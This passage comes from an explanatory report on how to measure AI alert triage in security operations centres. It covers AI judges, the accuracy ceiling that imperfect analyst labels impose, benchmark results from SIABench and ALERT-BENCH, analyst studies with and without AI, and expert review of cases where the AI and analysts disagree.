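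However, all 40 real reports in the study concluded that the alert was harmless, so the study can't show whether the judge would notice a report that wrongly dismissed an attack. In at least one category of planted defect, the researchers kept the report's conclusion and removed only the reasoning behind it. The test was mainly about whether reports justify their conclusions, which is useful to know but is little evidence of whether the conclusions are true.

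In the example of the thief on the hotel network, the AI could close the alert with a clear report that cites the accountant's flight booking. A second AI that reads only this report may give it full marks. Giving the second AI the logs would help, but it could still draw the same wrong conclusion from them. The risk is greatest if both use the same underlying model. Even different methods can fail on the same cases. In the comparison described earlier, five ways of using AI all missed the same 26 attacks.

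An AI judge can also disagree with people when rating AI output. Okada and colleagues asked three experienced practitioners to rate the accuracy of feedback from two versions of their system. They gave the simple prompt 4.0 out of 5 and the full system 3.67, partly because the full system dwelt on minor issues. A language model reversed the order, rating the simple prompt 4.15 and the full system 4.41. Three people are too few to settle which ranking was right, but the disagreement is a reason to keep checking AI judges against human ones.

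*SIR-Bench* first used a language model to decide whether an agent's report contained the expected findings. Human annotators often disagreed with the model's decisions, so *SIR-Bench* replaced it with a simple measure of overlapping text, which matched the annotators 91.3% of the time. For a different check, *SIR-Bench* has an AI judge assume that no security activity took place unless the report provides concrete evidence. This is a good defence against invented attacks, but when a SOC checks auto-closed alerts, the judge should instead assume that the alert may be an attack and look for evidence that rules it out.

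The safest role for a second AI is to choose cases for people to review. It could re-examine all 10,000 cases closed in a quarter and select the 300 that look most doubtful. Analysts would review those blind, along with a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They could use the random sample to estimate how many attacks both AIs had missed, except those the analysts also failed to recognise.

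### Which standard suits which recommendation

| Standard | Recommendations it suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known-answer cases | Closing or escalating alerts; investigation reports on staged attacks | Covers only attacks that somebody thought to plant |
| Confirmed breaches and forensic findings | Closing or escalating alerts; whether a contained machine really had an intruder | Arrives late and omits undiscovered attacks |
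| Working exploits | The technical part of patching priorities | A failed attempt doesn't prove that a flaw is safe |
| Panel with adjudication | Severity ratings; containment decisions; disputed alerts | Members may share a misunderstanding |
| Cooke's method | Probabilities and costs behind patching priorities and containment rules | Takes a lot of preparation and needs suitable calibration questions |
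| Dawid–Skene and Hui–Walter | Large numbers of decisions to close or escalate | Overrates raters who share mistakes |
| A second AI as judge | Written reports; choosing doubtful closures for human review | May have the same blind spots as the first AI |

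## What is the comparison worth where the AI is better than the analysts?

Comparing an AI with analysts assumes that the analysts are usually right when the two disagree. If the AI is more accurate, most of the disagreements counted as AI errors are actually mistakes by the analysts.

### The ceiling set by the reference

Suppose an analyst decides 400 cases and gets 360 right, or 90%. Two AIs decide the same cases. AI A makes 12 mistakes, four of them on cases the analyst also got wrong. AI B makes 36 mistakes and shares 30 of them with the analyst.

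| | AI A | AI B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 352 | 354 |
| AI right, analyst wrong | 36 | 10 |
| AI wrong, analyst right | 8 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 30 |
| AI's true accuracy | 97% | 91% |
| Agreement with the analyst | 89% | 96% |

AI B scores seven points higher than AI A in the comparison, although it makes three times as many mistakes. The 36 cases that AI A got right and the analyst got wrong all count as errors. A perfect AI would score only 90%, the analyst's accuracy. An AI can score higher only by repeating some of the analyst's mistakes.

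*TamilEOT* (2026) estimates this ceiling for an AI that detects when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. About 97.1% of the test's labels are correct, so an AI that scored much higher would be agreeing with wrong labels. The best model scores 86%, so the ceiling doesn't yet matter for this task. The estimate is rough because it comes from one person listening to 197 clips, and three of that person's answers were wrong.

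Recall and precision have similar ceilings. A perfect AI's measured recall equals the analyst's precision, which was only 64% in the earlier example of an imperfect reviewer, and its measured precision equals the analyst's recall. The agent's original verdicts in Microsoft's phishing trial were all correct, but they would have had a recall of 42% and a precision of 79% if scored against the unaided analysts' verdicts.

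Medical researchers have the same problem. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* recommends having several experts interpret the same data so that researchers can measure how well the experts agree and correct the test's scores accordingly.

More careful wording also helps. When the reference is imperfect, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC Laboratory Medicine Best Practices initiative* prefers "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" to the usual accuracy terms. A SOC could likewise report that its AI flagged 85% of the alerts that analysts called attacks, which readers are less likely to misunderstand than "85% recall".

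### How good AI triage is

Three tests published in 2026 measure AI triage without using analysts' verdicts as the correct answers, so their scores don't have this ceiling.

In March, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) introduced SIABench in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. They generated 135 alerts from two public collections of network traffic whose creators had labelled the hostile traffic. In October, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduced ALERT-BENCH, which replays four days of logs containing a known attack. It has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. In November, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested triage in a simulated technology company.

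| Test | Model | Attack alerts kept open | Harmless alerts closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIABench | GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 80 of 80 |
| SIABench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 73 of 80 |
| ALERT-BENCH | GPT-4.1, best existing approach | 134 of 225 | 1,021 of 1,022 |
| ALERT-BENCH | GPT-4.1, researchers' own method | 218 of 225 | 1,010 of 1,022 |
| Simulated company | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 28 of 59 | about 92% |
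| Simulated company | Gemini 4, low reasoning effort | 38 of 59 | about 90% |

All of these systems were good at closing harmless alerts, but they differed greatly in how many alerts about attacks they also closed. In the simulation, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack, and Gemini 4 closed 21. Some of those attacks had also raised other alerts, so analysts could still have found them. Of the 39 attacks that the detection tools had caught, flash-lite left 17 with no open alert and Gemini 4 left 12.

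GPT-5 caught 52 of 55 attacks on SIABench, which is impressive, but a sample that small is consistent with a true recall of anywhere from about 85% to 98%. The models also did less well on full investigations. Jajodia and colleagues gave them 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which file an attacker had downloaded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly for only eight incidents and GPT-5 for five, although both averaged about 80% correct per incident.

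None of the three tests gave the same alerts to human analysts, so they can't show that the AI was better than people. Microsoft's trial did compare the two, and the AI was clearly better, but only at classifying reported emails.

The first two tests used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, which are no longer the newest models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, all released in June or July 2026, and newer models have followed. The best current models would probably do better than those tested. Gemini 4 is much more recent, but it was tested at a low-effort setting.

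### Why the results differ so much

One reason is access to evidence. SIABench gives the AI a file of network traffic for each alert, so the AI has to interpret the evidence but not find it. In ALERT-BENCH, the AI starts with only the alert and has to search the logs itself.

Those searches often failed. With one common approach, GPT-4.1 dismissed 99% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, and 30% when at least one did. An empty result shows only that nothing matched that search, but the AI often treated it as a reason to close the alert.

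How well the AI performs also depends heavily on how an organisation sets up the model. The ALERT-BENCH researchers built a system called AIDA, which divides the work between several AI roles. One gathers evidence and gives a verdict, another challenges the verdict using only that evidence, and a third decides. AIDA closes an alert only if it has evidence of a harmless explanation or has done a sufficiently complete search, which is a stricter standard than the five existing approaches used. With the same model and search tools as those approaches, it caught 23 of the 26 attack alerts that all five had missed. It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts overall.

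The setup mattered in the simulation too. In its recommended version, a fixed policy sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close the others only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the model's verdict determined whether analysts would see 25 of the detected attacks, and it lost none of them. In three new periods, it lost four of 23. The policy was one of several improvements in this version, which also used better detection rules and combined evidence about linked accounts and devices.

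The data also differ. About 41% of SIABench's alerts are from attacks, far more than in most SOCs. ALERT-BENCH has a more realistic mix, but two web-server rules produced 220 of its 225 attack alerts, nearly all from an attacker scanning for weaknesses. An AI that learned to recognise those scans would score well even if it missed rarer kinds of attack. AIDA missed all three alerts in the service scanning category.

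A SOC therefore can't assume from a model's published score that its own AI is better than its analysts. It has to test the whole system, including the searches the AI can run and the rules for closing an alert.

### Analysts with and without AI

An AI can also improve analysts' own decisions. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a not-for-profit security organisation, asked 148 people with varying SOC experience to investigate two alerts and decide whether each needed further action. It randomly assigned them to work either manually or with Dropzone AI's product. One alert concerned public access to cloud storage and the other failed logins.

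Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives the accuracy figures, and Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* gives the times.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud storage: correct conclusion | 97% | 68% |
| Cloud storage: time taken | 58 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Failed logins: correct conclusion | 85% | 63% |
| Failed logins: time taken | 30 minutes | 78 minutes |

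Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study. The Cloud Security Alliance says that its own analysts interpreted the data and that Dropzone AI, a corporate member, did not influence the content of the research.

The differences are large and the assignment was random, so the AI probably helped with these two alerts. But two alerts are too few to show how often it would help across a SOC's normal work, or how often it would mislead analysts. Thoroughness dropped between the alerts by 29% without AI and 16% with it. The study attributes the drop to fatigue, but differences between the two alerts could explain part of this.

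Experts also set the standard here, since the scoring guide came from their model answers. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows why this matters. AI help significantly improved non-expert annotators' accuracy when the researchers scored it against the original labels, but the apparent benefit depended strongly on the reference. The researchers could not settle which of two conflicting references was closer to the truth.

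### The case for keeping experts as the standard

One argument for keeping experts as the standard is that they know things about the organisation that the AI can't look up. At Banstola and colleagues' university SOC, for example, the AI assistant called 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were alerts about a tunnel, a connection that can make a device inside the network reachable from outside. Each tunnel looked suspicious on its own, but the analysts knew that students often set up tunnels for their own projects.

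An AI scored against public data could be excellent at recognising tunnels and still waste this university's time. The analysts know that most tunnels there are harmless, but that doesn't prove that a particular one is, and an intruder could hide among the student projects.

Organisations can also write much of this knowledge down. ALERT-BENCH suggests giving the AI access to account roles, the purpose of each machine and records of approved maintenance. Each of these records removes one of the analysts' advantages over the AI.

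The other argument is that analysts are responsible for the decision. Banstola and colleagues point out that an analyst has to close the ticket and answer for the decision, even if the AI supplied wrong information. That responsibility is a good reason to let analysts overrule the AI, but it doesn't make them more accurate. The argument is strongest for decisions about acceptable risk, such as whether to disconnect a payroll server, where somebody has to choose on the organisation's behalf.

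Even then, the SOC has to decide whose judgement to compare the AI's against. Chen and colleagues cite interviews that found inherent disagreements between SOC managers and their analysts. If a manager wants every unfamiliar tunnel investigated but the analysts close them all, an AI that matches the analysts breaks the manager's policy.

### The case for evidence anyone can check

The alternative is to judge an answer by its evidence, whether it came from the AI or an analyst. For example, if the AI's output attributes the São Paulo login to the accountant's usual laptop, a reviewer can compare the device's identifier with earlier logins. The reviewer doesn't need to be better at triage than the AI to do this.

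Software can check some claims. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight models on finding software flaws and concluded that controlling false positives required deterministic confirmation, a check that always gives the same result for the same input. A program that tries to exploit a reported flaw can show whether the exploit works, at least under the test conditions.

Analysts also seem to want evidence they can check quickly. Banstola and colleagues' assistant at first reported its search results only as text, and analysts used it on three tickets in about four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, analysts used it on 105 tickets over the next two months. The language model might have invented the text, but the assistant's software captured the screenshots directly from the sources, and the model had no way to produce images.

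However, genuine evidence can still be used to support a wrong conclusion. In the assistant's one clear error, an alert contained a link to a known malware sample, included only as background on the detection rule. The assistant looked up the sample and reported it as if it had been found on the university's machine. A screenshot of the malware's entry would have been authentic but would not have shown any connection to the machine. The reviewer has to check both that the evidence is real and that it supports the claim.

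Evidence is hardest to judge when the AI closes an alert, because the AI is claiming that something is absent. "No forwarding rule found" means little unless the AI searched the right mailbox over the right dates. An evidence standard for closures should require the AI to list its searches and their results, including any searches that failed. AIDA keeps such a record. It made about 4.8 searches on average before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

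### Having experts examine the disagreements

A compromise is to have an expert examine the cases where the AI and the analyst disagree. The expert sees both answers and the evidence for each, preferably without knowing which came from the AI, and can request more searches.

Having an expert review the disagreements removes much of the unfairness to a good AI. In the example of 400 cases, AI A disagreed with the analyst in 44. If the evidence were good enough, the expert would find that AI A was right in 36 of those, and its score would rise from 89% to 98%.

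Having the expert examine the disagreements is also an efficient way to find the AI's mistakes. Eight of AI A's 12 mistakes are among the 44 disagreements, so the expert would find a mistake in about one in six of the cases examined, compared with one in 33 in a random sample of all 400 cases. Comparing an AI with less accurate analysts can therefore still show where it needs correcting, even though the agreement rate is a poor measure of how good it is.

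*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) used this approach to test AI that detects false statements in medical text. When an AI judge found an error in a section where no annotator had, a medical expert or a fact-checker decided who was right. The resulting labels showed that individual annotators had missed many errors. A reference based only on their unanimous answers would have counted some of the AI's correct findings as mistakes.

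*Beyond Majority Vote* suggests that the annotators' comments may have influenced adjudicators who were medical experts more than those who were fact-checkers, whose instructions told them more directly to consult outside sources. A SOC could give its adjudicator similar instructions and hide the original analyst's comments until the adjudicator has checked the logs.

### When both are wrong

Reviewing only disagreements is a form of the discrepant resolution described earlier, so it misses every mistake that the AI and the analyst share.

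As a result, the worse AI can still look better. AI B disagrees with the analyst in only 16 cases and is right in ten of them, so its score after the expert's review is 98.5%. That is slightly higher than AI A's 98%, although AI B's true accuracy is 91% and AI A's is 97%. The 30 mistakes AI B shares with the analyst still count as correct after the review.

| | AI A | AI B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 97% | 91% |
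| Score before reviewing disagreements | 89% | 96% |
| Score after reviewing disagreements | 98% | 98.5% |
| Mistakes the review finds | 8 of 12 | 6 of 36 |

If the expert also examined a random sample of 100 agreements for each AI, the sample would contain about eight shared mistakes for AI B and about one for AI A, which is usually enough to tell the two AIs apart. Shared mistakes may be much rarer in triage. If one in 1,000 agreed closures is a missed attack, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any. Planted attacks and later forensic findings are better at revealing such cases, because they can expose a mistake even when the AI and the analyst agree.

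Examining a case where the expert and the AI agree also requires new searches. ALERT-BENCH tested AIDA on a second set of 337 alerts, and AIDA missed one of the 20 that came from attacks. The attacker had rapidly requested many web addresses to find hidden pages. AIDA searched for only one of those addresses, which appeared just once, so it found nothing except the original alert. The role that challenges verdicts and the role that makes the final decision both accepted the conclusion. An expert who saw only those search results might well have agreed too, but a search for other requests from the same source would probably have revealed the attack.
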